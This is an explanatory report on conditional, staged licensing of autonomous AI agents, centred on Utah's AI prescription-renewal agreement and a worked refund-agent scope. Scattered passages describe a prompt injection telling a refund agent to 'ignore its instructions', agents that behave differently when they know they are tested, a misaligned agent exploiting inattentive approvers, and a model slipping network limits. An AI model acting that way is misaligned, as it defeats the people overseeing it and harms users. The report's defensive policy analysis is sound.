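# Conditional licensing of autonomous AI agents that act in the real world

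## What a conditional licence for an autonomous system is

In October 2025 Utah signed a 12-month agreement that let an AI system renew prescriptions for its residents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) required a doctor to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor would check every renewal after it went to the pharmacy, and from then on only a monthly sample.

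A conditional licence is official permission to deploy a system, valid only while the holder meets stated conditions. The authority can widen, narrow or withdraw it. Learner drivers and newly qualified doctors have long held similar permissions. Most software has not been licensed this way, although California has for some years issued staged permits for driverless vehicles. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the state's programme as the first in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions.

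The systems that need such licences are agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions towards a goal, with effects outside the conversation or program they run in. A self-driving car is an agent, and so is a system that sends a prescription renewal to a pharmacy, but a chatbot that only explains what a blood-pressure pill does is not. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency if it can work from vaguer goals, affect more through its actions and adapt more to changing circumstances. That description is probably right, but an authority cannot license a degree of agency, so it has to name the actions it permits.

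A stage is a period of the licence with its own limits on the system and its own level of human supervision. A promotion criterion is the evidence the holder must show before the system moves to a less supervised stage, such as a rate of agreement with human experts or a number of miles driven without a serious crash. The number of cases finished is weak evidence on its own because it doesn't measure how well the system handled them.

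A stage describes what an authority allows, whereas a level of autonomy describes how much control the user actually has over the system. Interface sorts agents into five levels, from narrow tasks under close user oversight to independent action with hardly any oversight. The same software can pass through several stages without being changed.

### The parts of a licence

Any conditional licence has to settle the same handful of matters, whatever the system does.

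- The holder is the company or person that receives the permission and answers for meeting its conditions. The agent cannot be the holder, since it has no money to pay damages and nothing to lose.
- The operating domain is the set of places, conditions, tasks or cases in which the system may act. For a car that means roads, speeds and weather; for a prescribing system, a list of drugs.
- The stages come with limits for each and a promotion criterion between them.
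- Supervision covers who checks the system's work, when, and with what power to stop it. It includes escalation, in which the system, or someone affected by it, hands a case to a human to decide.
- Reporting is what the holder must tell the authority and how often.
- The fallback is what the system does by itself when it cannot continue safely and no human has responded.
- The grounds for withdrawal state who can end the permission and for what reasons. Utah kept the right to end its agreement at any time, for any reason.

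These parts depend on one another. An authority can withdraw a licence only on the basis of what it learns, so inadequate reporting weakens its power to withdraw. Drafters can most easily overlook the fallback, because stopping is often safe. But a car that stops in a live traffic lane is a hazard, and a patient whose prescription renewal stalls may run out of a drug that is dangerous to quit suddenly.

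### Three forms of supervision

Under prior review, which engineers usually call having a human "in the loop", a human approves each action before it takes effect. It is the only form of supervision that can prevent a harmful action, provided the reviewer recognises the harm. It is also the slowest, because the agent can work no faster than its reviewers. A reviewer who sees only the actions an agent proposes will miss those it should have proposed but did not, such as a renewal it wrongly refused. A licence can address this by requiring review of refusals too.

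Live monitoring means that a human watches the system act and can stop or correct it ("on the loop"). It works for actions that unfold over time and that a person can see going wrong, as when a safety driver brakes to avoid a collision. A bank transfer or a sent email is complete before the person monitoring has finished reading it, so live monitoring can prevent harm from such actions only if somebody can undo them afterwards.

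Retrospective review happens after the action has taken effect, and covers either all actions or a sample. It can prevent repeats of a mistake, but not the harm in the case under review, unless there is still time to reverse the action, as when a pharmacist has not yet handed over the pills. Sampling makes review less effective because reviewers may never see the mistake. If an agent makes ten errors in a month and reviewers read a random 5 per cent of that month's cases, their chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Reading 10 per cent of cases raises it to about 65 per cent. Both figures optimistically assume that reviewers spot every error in the cases they read. Sampling works well for finding common faults but is likely to miss rare ones, including grave ones.

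In practice, developers mix the three. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* and its companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describe how OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to keep watching on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. They also cite measurements by the AI company Anthropic showing that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, but also interrupt the agent more often. Without outside requirements, people seem to shift from prior review towards live monitoring as they gain experience, and a staged licence requires someone to justify that shift with evidence.

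### Waivers, approvals, company policies and model releases

Legally, Utah's agreement is a sandbox waiver. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator suspends named rules for a limited time so that a company can try a product under supervision. Utah's professional licensing division promised not to enforce certain rules, including the ban on practising without a licence, and the parties agreed that this was "a grant of regulatory mitigation only", with no endorsement of the product. A waiver can still function like a conditional licence. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, Utah's statute defines mitigation to include restitution to users, time to correct violations, civil fines and other terms suited to the technology, which leaves plenty of room for conditions and stages.

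A licence under a standing law can continue for as long as the holder meets its conditions, whereas Utah's waiver could run for only 12 months, with a single extension of up to 12 more. After that, the ordinary rules return unless someone has changed them, so even an agent that has passed every stage of the waiver can lose its permission to operate.

Product approval is narrower and establishes only whether a product, as designed, meets set requirements before it goes on sale. That suits a product that does not change after it is examined. But an agent's maker may replace the underlying model within months, and the agent will meet situations that no test contained. Approval regimes often require monitoring after sale, so they overlap with conditional licensing. However, an approval typically allows sale to the whole market at once, while a conditional licence can limit the agent to a few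 hundred people at first.

Companies also write staged permission into their own policies. Amazon Web Services recommends what it calls "progressive autonomy deployment", in which an agent starts under mandatory human oversight and drops automatically to a lower level of autonomy after a security event. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose four stages for businesses:

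1. The agent gives advice and a human decides.
2. The agent and a human plan and act together.
3. The agent carries out limited tasks alone, under human review.
4. The agent works more freely inside limits that the organisation sets and audits.

The proposal calls for each move upwards to be based on demonstrated reliability, but it does not specify how much is required. Its worked example, an agent that answers customers' email, illustrates the scheme without testing it. A more serious problem with any voluntary scheme is that the company sets the criterion, judges whether its own agent has met it, and can abandon the scheme when a competitor moves faster, while no outsider can withdraw the agent's permission.

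The word "licensing" is now also used for government permission to release a model, which is different from a conditional licence for an agent. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. This system determines whether a model may reach the public. Thousands of agents in different domains can be built on one released model, and permission to release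 it does not settle whether one of those agents may renew prescriptions in Utah, for which patients, or under whose supervision.

### Where the law requires permission

The clearest requirements today apply to actions that a human would also need permission to take, such as prescribing drugs or driving on public roads. An agent that does either needs a licence, a permit or a waiver. An agent that answers a company's email, buys train tickets or edits code generally needs no permission of its own, though contract, data protection and computer-misuse law still apply to the people responsible for it.

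As of 5 December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require a general licence for software agents, though this claim deserves some caution because the evidence is only that none has been found. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues surveyed rules and guidance on agents in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. They describe no such licence and conclude that governance lags behind the way developers grant and adjust autonomy.

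The European Union comes closest to a general regime. Its AI Act regulates systems by use and has no separate category for agents, so an agent that screens job applicants counts as high-risk, while one that arranges meetings usually does not. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, interrupt them with a stop button, and disregard, override or reverse their output. This requirement does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety law.

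Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt from the rules unless their designs change significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. While the law was still in draft, Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reported the objection that this exemption rewards companies for rushing their riskiest systems to market. The final text kept the exemption. Its effect on agents depends on what counts as a significant design change, and makers who often rebuild their agents may soon lose it.

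The Act's provisions on testing look more like conditional licensing. Article 57 requires member states to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. In a sandbox, the provider and the authority agree a plan to develop and test a system for a limited time before it goes on the market. The plan may include tests in real-world conditions. The amended article also lets the European Commission's AI Office open its own sandbox, chiefly for systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as the agents that the large AI laboratories sell.

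Outside a sandbox, Article 60 allows real-world tests of high-risk systems under a testing plan. The national authority must approve the plan, though 30 days of silence count as approval where national law allows that, and Article 61 requires participants' informed consent. The new Article 60a lets member states permit similar tests for products under separate safety laws, such as aircraft and machinery. These are all forms of staged permission before sale. After sale, the Act relies on product requirements and monitoring, with no further supervised stages. The amendment mentions "Agentic AI" in a new Annex XIV, but only within a code that testing bodies use to state which technologies they are competent to assess.

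Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has published guidance, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. As Bengio and colleagues summarise it, organisations should define the points at which an agent must wait for human approval, including high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Developers should also give each agent only the tools it needs. A company could copy most of a licence's supervision clause from the framework, but no authority grants or withdraws permission under it.

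China's 2026 documents go further towards central records. By the same account, the Cyberspace Administration of China's implementation guide on agents calls for a central registration platform where people can look up an agent's developer, how it is deployed, its declared capabilities and its compliance certification. The industry ministry has separately recommended that deployers give agents only the access a task needs and never let them run with administrator privileges. A register lets an authority see which agents exist, but it would become a licence only if the authority made registration a condition of operating and could remove an agent from the register.

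Specialists now widely agree on the idea behind conditional licensing. The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies and government institutes. Its tenth principle for agents, on human oversight, is that greater autonomy should be "earned rather than granted by default", with developers relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. The fourth is that deployment needs continuing reassessment and cannot rest on a one-time approval. These principles have no legal force, and Bengio and colleagues call the consensus a scientific one and "not a policy document". They describe the findings on agents as exploratory and give no figure for how reliable an agent must be before its supervision is relaxed.

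Earned autonomy also assumes that an agent's conduct under supervision predicts its conduct without it, and a licensing authority should want to test that assumption. Bengio and colleagues list among their research priorities evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and their guidance on agents does not cover systems that work exactly as built while pursuing the wrong goals. A spotless record under close supervision would be poor evidence of how such an agent would behave at the next stage, unless the supervision included checks the agent could not anticipate.

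## Deciding what the licence covers and who holds it

An agent's record is evidence only about the work its licence allowed, so a drafter has to define the operating domain before anyone starts collecting a record. The licence can limit the agent by place and conditions, by a closed list of tasks or cases, or by type of action. Most workable licences will need all three kinds of limit.

### Three ways to draw the boundary

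A licence for a driverless car might allow it to drive on mapped streets in one city, at up to 35 miles an hour, outside heavy rain and fog. Limits like these suit machines whose dangers come mostly from their surroundings, and an inspector can use the car's logs to check that it kept to them. But fog can close in halfway through a journey, and roadworks can make yesterday's map wrong, so the car must also be able to recognise when it is outside its licensed conditions and respond safely. Such limits hardly work for software, because an agent running in Leeds can change a database in Virginia as easily as one in the same building.

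A closed list names the tasks or cases the agent may take on and forbids the rest, as Utah's list of drugs does. It is easy to audit if the items are narrow enough. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that use people's online accounts for them, argues that permission to compare products should not cover paying for them, nor permission to summarise messages cover sending them. The list also needs exclusions, because even a narrow item that is usually harmless can sometimes be dangerous, as a routine drug can be for a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail. An agent can also combine permitted steps into something nobody meant to permit. If it may look up customer records and send emails, it can email a customer's record to a stranger.

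Sorting by type of action separates reading, proposing, taking actions that can be undone, and taking actions that can't. One rule then covers tasks that nobody foresaw. It may also require little review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model to classify 998,481 actions that agents had taken through its public interface, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. If that is roughly right, a licence could require prior review of every irreversible action and still let more than 99 per cent of actions proceed without it. The irreversible share is probably higher in other fields, since nearly half of these actions came from software engineering, where saved versions make changes unusually easy to undo.

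*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out rules that sort tools into five classes by reversibility. Any tool the system doesn't recognise goes into the strictest class.

| Class | What can follow the action | Default permission |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing outside has changed | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or spend from a pre-approved budget |
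| R3 | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can recall the result or make up for it | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if there is a full copy of the earlier state, the agent has the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The paper's experiments show why these conditions are strict. In one, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and the agent then restored its saved copy, which erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. In another, reopening a closed browser tab brought back text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

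People also disagree about which class an action belongs in. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft classifications with help from an AI system, agreed with only 75, and rated 67 of the others as harder to undo than the draft had. This was one author's review, not a test of independent judges. But if the scheme's own makers disagree with their draft about half the time, a company and a regulator will probably disagree with each other too.

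Reading data can also be harmful. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs, some of which contained attacks, and could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular action. A rule requiring approval for any action that writes or changes data would have triggered a request in 18 of them. A stricter rule, which also requires approval before an agent that has read data contacts any destination not on a list, would have triggered a request in all 29. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have added only nine requests to the simpler rule's 1,895. It flagged all 11 additional attacks because it treats visiting a web page as a possible way to send data out. The replay can't show whether a human would have refused the requests.

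Reversibility doesn't measure how bad the result is. Emailing a customer is R4, because the customer can't unread the message, while knocking a hospital's booking system offline for an afternoon is only R3. Waghmare and Sufi accept that their classes are no substitute for judging severity. An authority needs to assess both reversibility and severity. Where the sums are small, it can sensibly allow irreversible actions up to a total that the holder can afford to lose.

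### Why a general-purpose software agent is hard to bound

Unlike a car, a general-purpose software agent may gain new tools and passwords within days, and its users give it tasks in plain language. It can also reach systems that nobody listed by following a link, using a credential it finds in a file, or asking another agent for help. A broad credential is enough for serious damage, as when an agent deleted data belonging to the software company PocketOS.

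Toolmakers' own labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive", aren't enough to decide what a licence should cover. Waghmare and Sufi compared these labels with their own draft classes and found that the two differed for 118 of 481 tools. What a tool can do depends on the account it uses. A database tool that is harmless with a read-only login can erase the company's records with an administrator's login.

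Delegation makes the limits of a licence even less clear. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposed scheme for authorising agents, ranks passing authority to other agents as its highest level of autonomy, above acting alone. If a licence doesn't address delegation, an agent could hand its work to a system that nobody has examined.

Any list of forbidden actions for an autonomous agent will be incomplete, so it is better for a licence to limit the accounts the agent can use, the network addresses it can reach and the money it can move. Systems outside the agent should block everything else. The drawback is that the agent becomes less general, and someone who bought it to deal with whatever comes up will find that it keeps stopping.

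### A worked scope for refunds

Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle refunds, and the draft permission reads, "The agent may issue refunds where appropriate, under human oversight." Nobody could enforce this, because it specifies no amount and no test of what is appropriate, and one employee glancing at a dashboard would count as human oversight.

A licence could start from OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents*, which recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it only reads or also writes, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The guide says actions such as large refunds should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent grows, but a licence would need to specify what amount counts as large.

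The limit also has to sit in the right place. The guide illustrates an attack in which a customer's message tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes such prompt injections, in which text from outside tries to override an agent's instructions, as common and dangerous. A cap written only into the agent's instructions is a cap that customers can try to talk it out of, so the payment system has to enforce it. A usable scope might read as follows, with figures that are only illustrative:

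- The agent may refund card purchases from this shop made in the past 60 days, and only to the card that paid.
- It may refund up to $50 an order and $100 a customer in any 30 days, and no more than $2,000 a day in total. Beyond any of these limits it may only propose a refund to a member of staff.
- It has its own payment credential, which can create refunds and do nothing else. The payment provider enforces the limits, and the agent cannot change them.
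- It may not handle gift cards, orders under investigation for fraud, orders that a bank is already disputing, or orders from the shop's own staff.
- It may not pass the task or the credential to another agent.
- Any customer whose request it turns down can have a person decide.

The daily total matters most because, with only the $50 limit, a fraudster who found wording that worked could use it on a thousand orders and take $50,000. If the total resets at the same hour every morning and staff check the figures at that hour every weekday, the longest gap between checks is from Friday to Monday, so the shop can lose at most three days' worth, or $6,000, unnoticed.

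The shop could reduce that further by having the agent create pending refunds that go out a day later. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) calls this write staging, and ranks drafts and pending records a level below final submissions and payments in what an agent can affect. The paper also insists that reversibility is a property of the action, regardless of who approved it, so a manager's signature on a $5,000 refund doesn't make the money easier to recover.

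### Autonomy levels and certificates

The scope fixes what the agent may do, but the shop still has to decide how much it does alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user:

1. As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time.
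3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent plans and acts.
4. As an approver, the user steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
5. As an observer, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing more.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" treats an agent's level of autonomy as a choice the developer makes, separate from how capable the agent is, and proposes "autonomy certificates" to record it. A certificate would set the highest level at which a given agent, with a given model, prompts and tools, may operate in a given environment. The issuer would be a third party, such as a government body like the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit tester like METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working agent together with an "autonomy case", a reasoned argument with evidence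 that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests.

Most existing evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also observes, but these can't measure how much an agent involves its user. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen pass mark. If it falls short, a standby user becomes more involved, first approving or rejecting its actions, then advising it, then sharing the work, until the agent passes. The agent's level corresponds to the least user involvement it needs to pass.

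An agent that never asks for help and gets the tasks wrong would fail the first round, so the procedure would probably give it a low autonomy level. Yet this is the kind of agent an authority most needs to catch. A better test would record separately how often the agent succeeds and how often it stops when it should. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the agent's controlling code without running it, which is cheaper and safer, but Feng and colleagues object that code alone doesn't capture how agent and user interact.

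They also raise problems with their own levels. Approvers may agree to everything without checking it, and a misaligned agent could exploit their inattention to gain more freedom. An agent may also fail to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that could send email and run commands on a computer, and found that they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond their abilities. This is a problem for any level that depends on the agent to ask.

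*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes gaps in its own, similar certificate scheme. There is no standard benchmark for comparing different auditors' certificates, and no settled procedure for renewing or revoking them. The most basic objection is that an autonomy level doesn't measure danger. Feng and colleagues themselves point out that an agent that needs only one click of approval to do something harmful is about as risky as one that needs none.

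### What an agent can do and what it may do

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues, who all work for the oil company ExxonMobil, criticise Feng's levels for lacking a method to assess an agent's abilities or the consequences of giving it more freedom. They use two scales instead. Capability runs from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. Allowed autonomy runs from A1, where a human starts every task, to A5, where humans only set policy. The levels in between are advice (A2), supervised action (A3) and pursuit of a goal within fixed limits (A4).

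Reviewers first assess the system's capability, which caps its permission level, so a C3 system can get A3 at most. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they lower the permission level until the risk is acceptable. A system too risky even at A1 goes back for redesign. Reviewers have to judge the whole system, because several agents that each rate C3 can together amount to C4.

Two ExxonMobil systems illustrate the method. One, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, rates C4 but runs at A3 because a badly managed repair can corrupt other data that depends on it. The other, which helps engineers who deal with about 20,000 field reports a year, rates C3. The company restricts it to advice because nobody can undo a sizing mistake once the equipment is down a well.

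This framework is more useful for a licensing authority because a better model raises the ceiling on what an agent could do without expanding what it is permitted to do. But the evidence for it is thin. Zheng and colleagues do not report error rates or incidents for either system, and they leave to future work how far different reviewers would agree. The central step, deciding whether a risk is acceptable, relies on the company's existing questionnaire, and a company may accept risks to its own data that the public would not accept to its prescriptions.

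Researchers also disagree about whether autonomy and reach can be set independently. Feng and colleagues say a developer can do this. Safin and Balta reply that in practice the two trade off, because an agent working alone gets less correction and so can safely be trusted with less. They illustrate this with curves that aren't based on data, but the reasoning is sound. It suggests that an authority should never extend an agent's reach and loosen its supervision in the same step, because if errors rose afterwards, nobody could tell which change had caused them.

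### Who should hold the licence

The developer of the underlying model is a poor choice of licence holder because it sees so little of how the model is used, even though it can change the model's behaviour for every user and usually has the most money. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot reliably link separate requests from a customer's agent into one session, and that a human may be reviewing the agent's work where Anthropic can't see it. A developer in that position can't promise, for instance, that a doctor checks every case.

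The company that builds the agent chooses its tools, instructions and default approvals, and can repair faults for all its customers. Each customer that deploys the agent connects it to the customer's own accounts and data. The customer controls those accounts, receives complaints and can switch the agent off the same day, but may not know why the agent went wrong.

A supervising professional, such as a doctor or an engineer, can judge individual cases and has a personal licence to lose. Making the professional responsible works while they see each case, but once the agent handles thousands, they answer for decisions that somebody else's software made. Utah's licensing division agreed not to discipline prescribers whose only involvement is that their names appear on the AI's renewals and who have no direct contact with the patient. That is fair to the doctors, but it removes the threat of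 discipline that normally applies to prescribing, so the conditions on the company have to make up for that loss.

In most cases the deploying organisation should hold the licence, because it can meet the conditions day to day. A contract should require the builder to supply logs, fixes and warnings. Utah did not have to choose between the two, because Doctronic both built the agent and runs it. Under its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the company cannot transfer the permission without written consent or use it for any other service. Drug Topics (2026) cites a second Utah agreement, whose parties are Legion Health PA and Legion Health, Inc. Joint holders make sense where one body employs the clinicians and another runs the software, provided the agreement states which one must act when something goes wrong.

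### Liability and insurance

The choice of holder also affects who pays. Interface argues that liability should follow control, and models this on British law on automated vehicles. In Britain, the person in charge of a car is not criminally liable for how it drives itself, and an earlier Act shields users from civil claims. Insurance is compulsory, and the insurer compensates the victim promptly, then recovers the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the crash. For agents, Interface would leave most liability with users at its three lower levels and shift it towards developers at the top two.

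It also warns of moral hazard, because people who know they won't pay may deploy very autonomous agents carelessly. It would therefore leave both sides with some liability. The British arrangement was untried when Interface wrote in April 2025, because self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads.

Utah's agreement requires Doctronic to cover any losses the state suffers from the scheme, and patients keep every legal remedy they had before. The company must also have the financial resources to deploy the system responsibly, but the agreement doesn't specify an amount. A stricter agreement would require insurance for a stated amount, based on the worst loss possible within the licence's scope. That loss is easy to work out for the refund agent but much harder for a prescribing agent, and an insurer with no claims history to go on may overestimate it or refuse cover.

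Some people make a serious case for dropping the licence and relying on liability alone. A company that must pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and knows its own agent better than any official does. Under liability alone, nobody has to foresee every task or wait months for permission to do something harmless. Licensing can also protect established firms from newcomers who can't afford the paperwork. This argument is probably right for the refund agent, because money can make good the losses and most of them fall on the shop itself. The scope above is still worth having as the shop's own rule, but no state authority needs to grant it.

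Liability is a weaker safeguard where the harm could exceed what the company owns. A firm with $5 million in assets that risks causing $50 million of damage can lose only a tenth of that amount, so it will take too little care unless it has to insure the rest. Victims may also struggle to find out which of several companies was at fault, or even that an agent was involved. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, predicts that developers will say they could not have foreseen a harm because an agent caused it in a novel way. The article argues that courts should relax the foreseeability test in favour of injured people when deciding whether a developer owed them a duty of care. Even if courts agree, victims will receive compensation only after they have been injured.

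Licensing makes most sense for harm that money can't repair or that the holder couldn't pay for. Liability should continue alongside it. A holder will point to its compliance as proof that it took reasonable care, and courts do consider legal requirements when they judge that. But a licence that replaced liability would give the holder no reason to do more than the licence requires.

### When an update voids the permission

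Suppose the refund agent has run well for six months when the developer of its underlying model releases a better one. If any change voids the permission, the shop will keep the old model, perhaps one with a known security flaw, to avoid a new application. Yet a permission that survives every change will soon cover a system that nobody has tested. Feng and colleagues propose a fairly strict rule, under which a change to the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment can invalidate its certificate, and the developer must then apply again. Minor updates would get a faster route, but the proposal doesn't define "minor".

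In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device must generally make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer describe future changes in its first application and get them approved along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, set out the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess the modifications' impact. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission for each. Some modifications still require one, according to the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

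A plan for the refund agent could list moving to a later version of the same model and rewording the prompt without changing the limits. For either change, the shop would test the new version on a fixed set of past requests, including known attacks, and then run it alongside the old one for two weeks, with only the old version's decisions taking effect. The shop would switch only if the new version did not wrongly pay or wrongly refuse refunds more often than the old one, and it would keep the old version ready to switch back if needed. The impact assessment would cover what might get worse, such as a more obliging model giving in to persistent customers. The plan would not cover a new tool, a broader credential or a higher cap. Each changes what the agent may do, so the shop would have to apply again.

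A licence can remain conditional after an agent passes its tests. *Soei* (2026) proposes giving agents that write software autonomy for one class of task at a time and withdrawing it automatically if results worsen past a threshold, for instance after a model upgrade. Automatic withdrawal is a sensible addition to any licensing plan, since some faults appear only in use.

The FDA's approach fits agents less well where it asks how the manufacturer will develop each change. A shop that rents its model from another company doesn't know how that company will train the next version, so the shop can describe only how it will test the result. The developer may also alter or retire a model on its own timetable. The licence holder therefore needs a contract that guarantees fixed versions and advance notice. If the developer retires the old version before the new one passes its tests, the agent should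 go back to proposing refunds for staff to approve.

Old tests can also miss new abilities. A stronger model may handle every past refund request as its predecessor did, yet be able to get round a network restriction that the earlier model never tried to bypass. Tests for an update should include new attempts to break the agent's limits as well as the familiar cases.

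## Staged permission for an AI that renews prescriptions in Utah

Utah's permission for Doctronic took effect on 24 October 2025, once the company, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's Division of Professional Licensing had all signed the agreement. Some of the permission's 12 months passed before there were any patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* dates the programme's start to December, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

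### What the state agreed not to enforce

Schedule A of the agreement lets the AI authorise a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's existing prescription. As long as Doctronic keeps to the terms, the licensing division relaxes several telehealth rules and the ban on unlicensed practice. Telehealth providers must normally meet legal requirements for documenting a patient's history and symptoms, but the AI counts as complying if it follows the workflow in Doctronic's proposal, which forms Schedule B. The company therefore wrote much of the rule it has to obey, though the state can amend the proposal. The company also does not have to generate and keep the medical records that telehealth patients would otherwise receive.

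Privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply in full, as does federal law, which no state can waive. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. If the FDA did intervene, Utah's promise not to enforce its own rules would do little to protect the company.

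Schedule C lists 192 drugs. Most are routine, such as statins, blood-pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and vitamins, but the list also includes blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding. The AI may not renew controlled substances such as opioids and stimulants. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a drug or change a dose.

### One request, from login to pharmacy

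Suppose a patient has no refills left for lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug on the list. The patient opens a free account on Doctronic's website. Doctronic must then explain that the patient is dealing with an AI, how the company will use the patient's data, and how to complain to the state. After the patient acknowledges this, an outside service checks their identity. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose and matches the name. Becker's Hospital Review adds that patients must show they are physically in Utah and that each renewal costs $4.

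Next, the system queries Surescripts, a network with records of filled prescriptions, to check whether a doctor has since changed the dose. The AI asks the patient why they take lisinopril, whether it is working, and whether there have been side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests that were due. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system sends the renewal to the patient's chosen pharmacy, marked as the work of an AI. In the first stage, a doctor licensed in Utah has to approve the renewal before the system sends it.

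A request can reach a doctor in three ways:

- The system escalates by itself if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if other information conflicts, or if the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines.
- The patient can ask for a doctor at any point.
- The pharmacist can send any of the AI's renewals back to a Doctronic doctor.

The workflow has a gap when the software cannot read the label or match the name on it to the patient. It shows an apology and an email address for technical support, but does not automatically refer the case to a doctor. The patient's right to ask for a doctor should still apply, but someone with only two tablets left could easily give up at that point.

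### How a company gets an agreement

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out eight steps for healthcare applicants:

1. The company and the office have an informal conversation.
2. The company submits a short proposal, typically of 2 to 10 pages.
3. The two sides discuss it, and the office brings in other government agencies.
4. The company submits an extended proposal, typically of 20 to 50 pages. The office reads it first, then outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public-health experience.
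5. The two sides discuss the reviewers' findings, and the office may ask for revisions.
6. The company provides a working version for the office to test and attack, along with its privacy, insurance and customer agreements.
7. The two sides negotiate the terms.
8. They sign, and the company may deploy.

Doctronic's proposal was 10 pages long, about the right length for step 2 today. Either the office accepted less from its first prescribing company than it now asks for, or it raised its standards afterwards. The outside reviewers in step 4 now include members of the relevant professional boards, but Utah's medical board learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the system was live.

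After launch, companies send the office data every month and are expected to publish a report every quarter. That report should give the current stage, the date of each promotion and the results that triggered it. It should also compare the rate of disagreement between the AI and its reviewers to the rate among human reviewers. This is a good standard, but Doctronic's agreement doesn't specify any result that would trigger a promotion.

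### Three stages without a pass mark

| Stage | Cases | Doctors' review | Measures added at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves; agreement with doctors; successful transmission to the pharmacy |
| Second | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
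| Third | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction; time taken |

In the third stage, the company must also analyse escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year.

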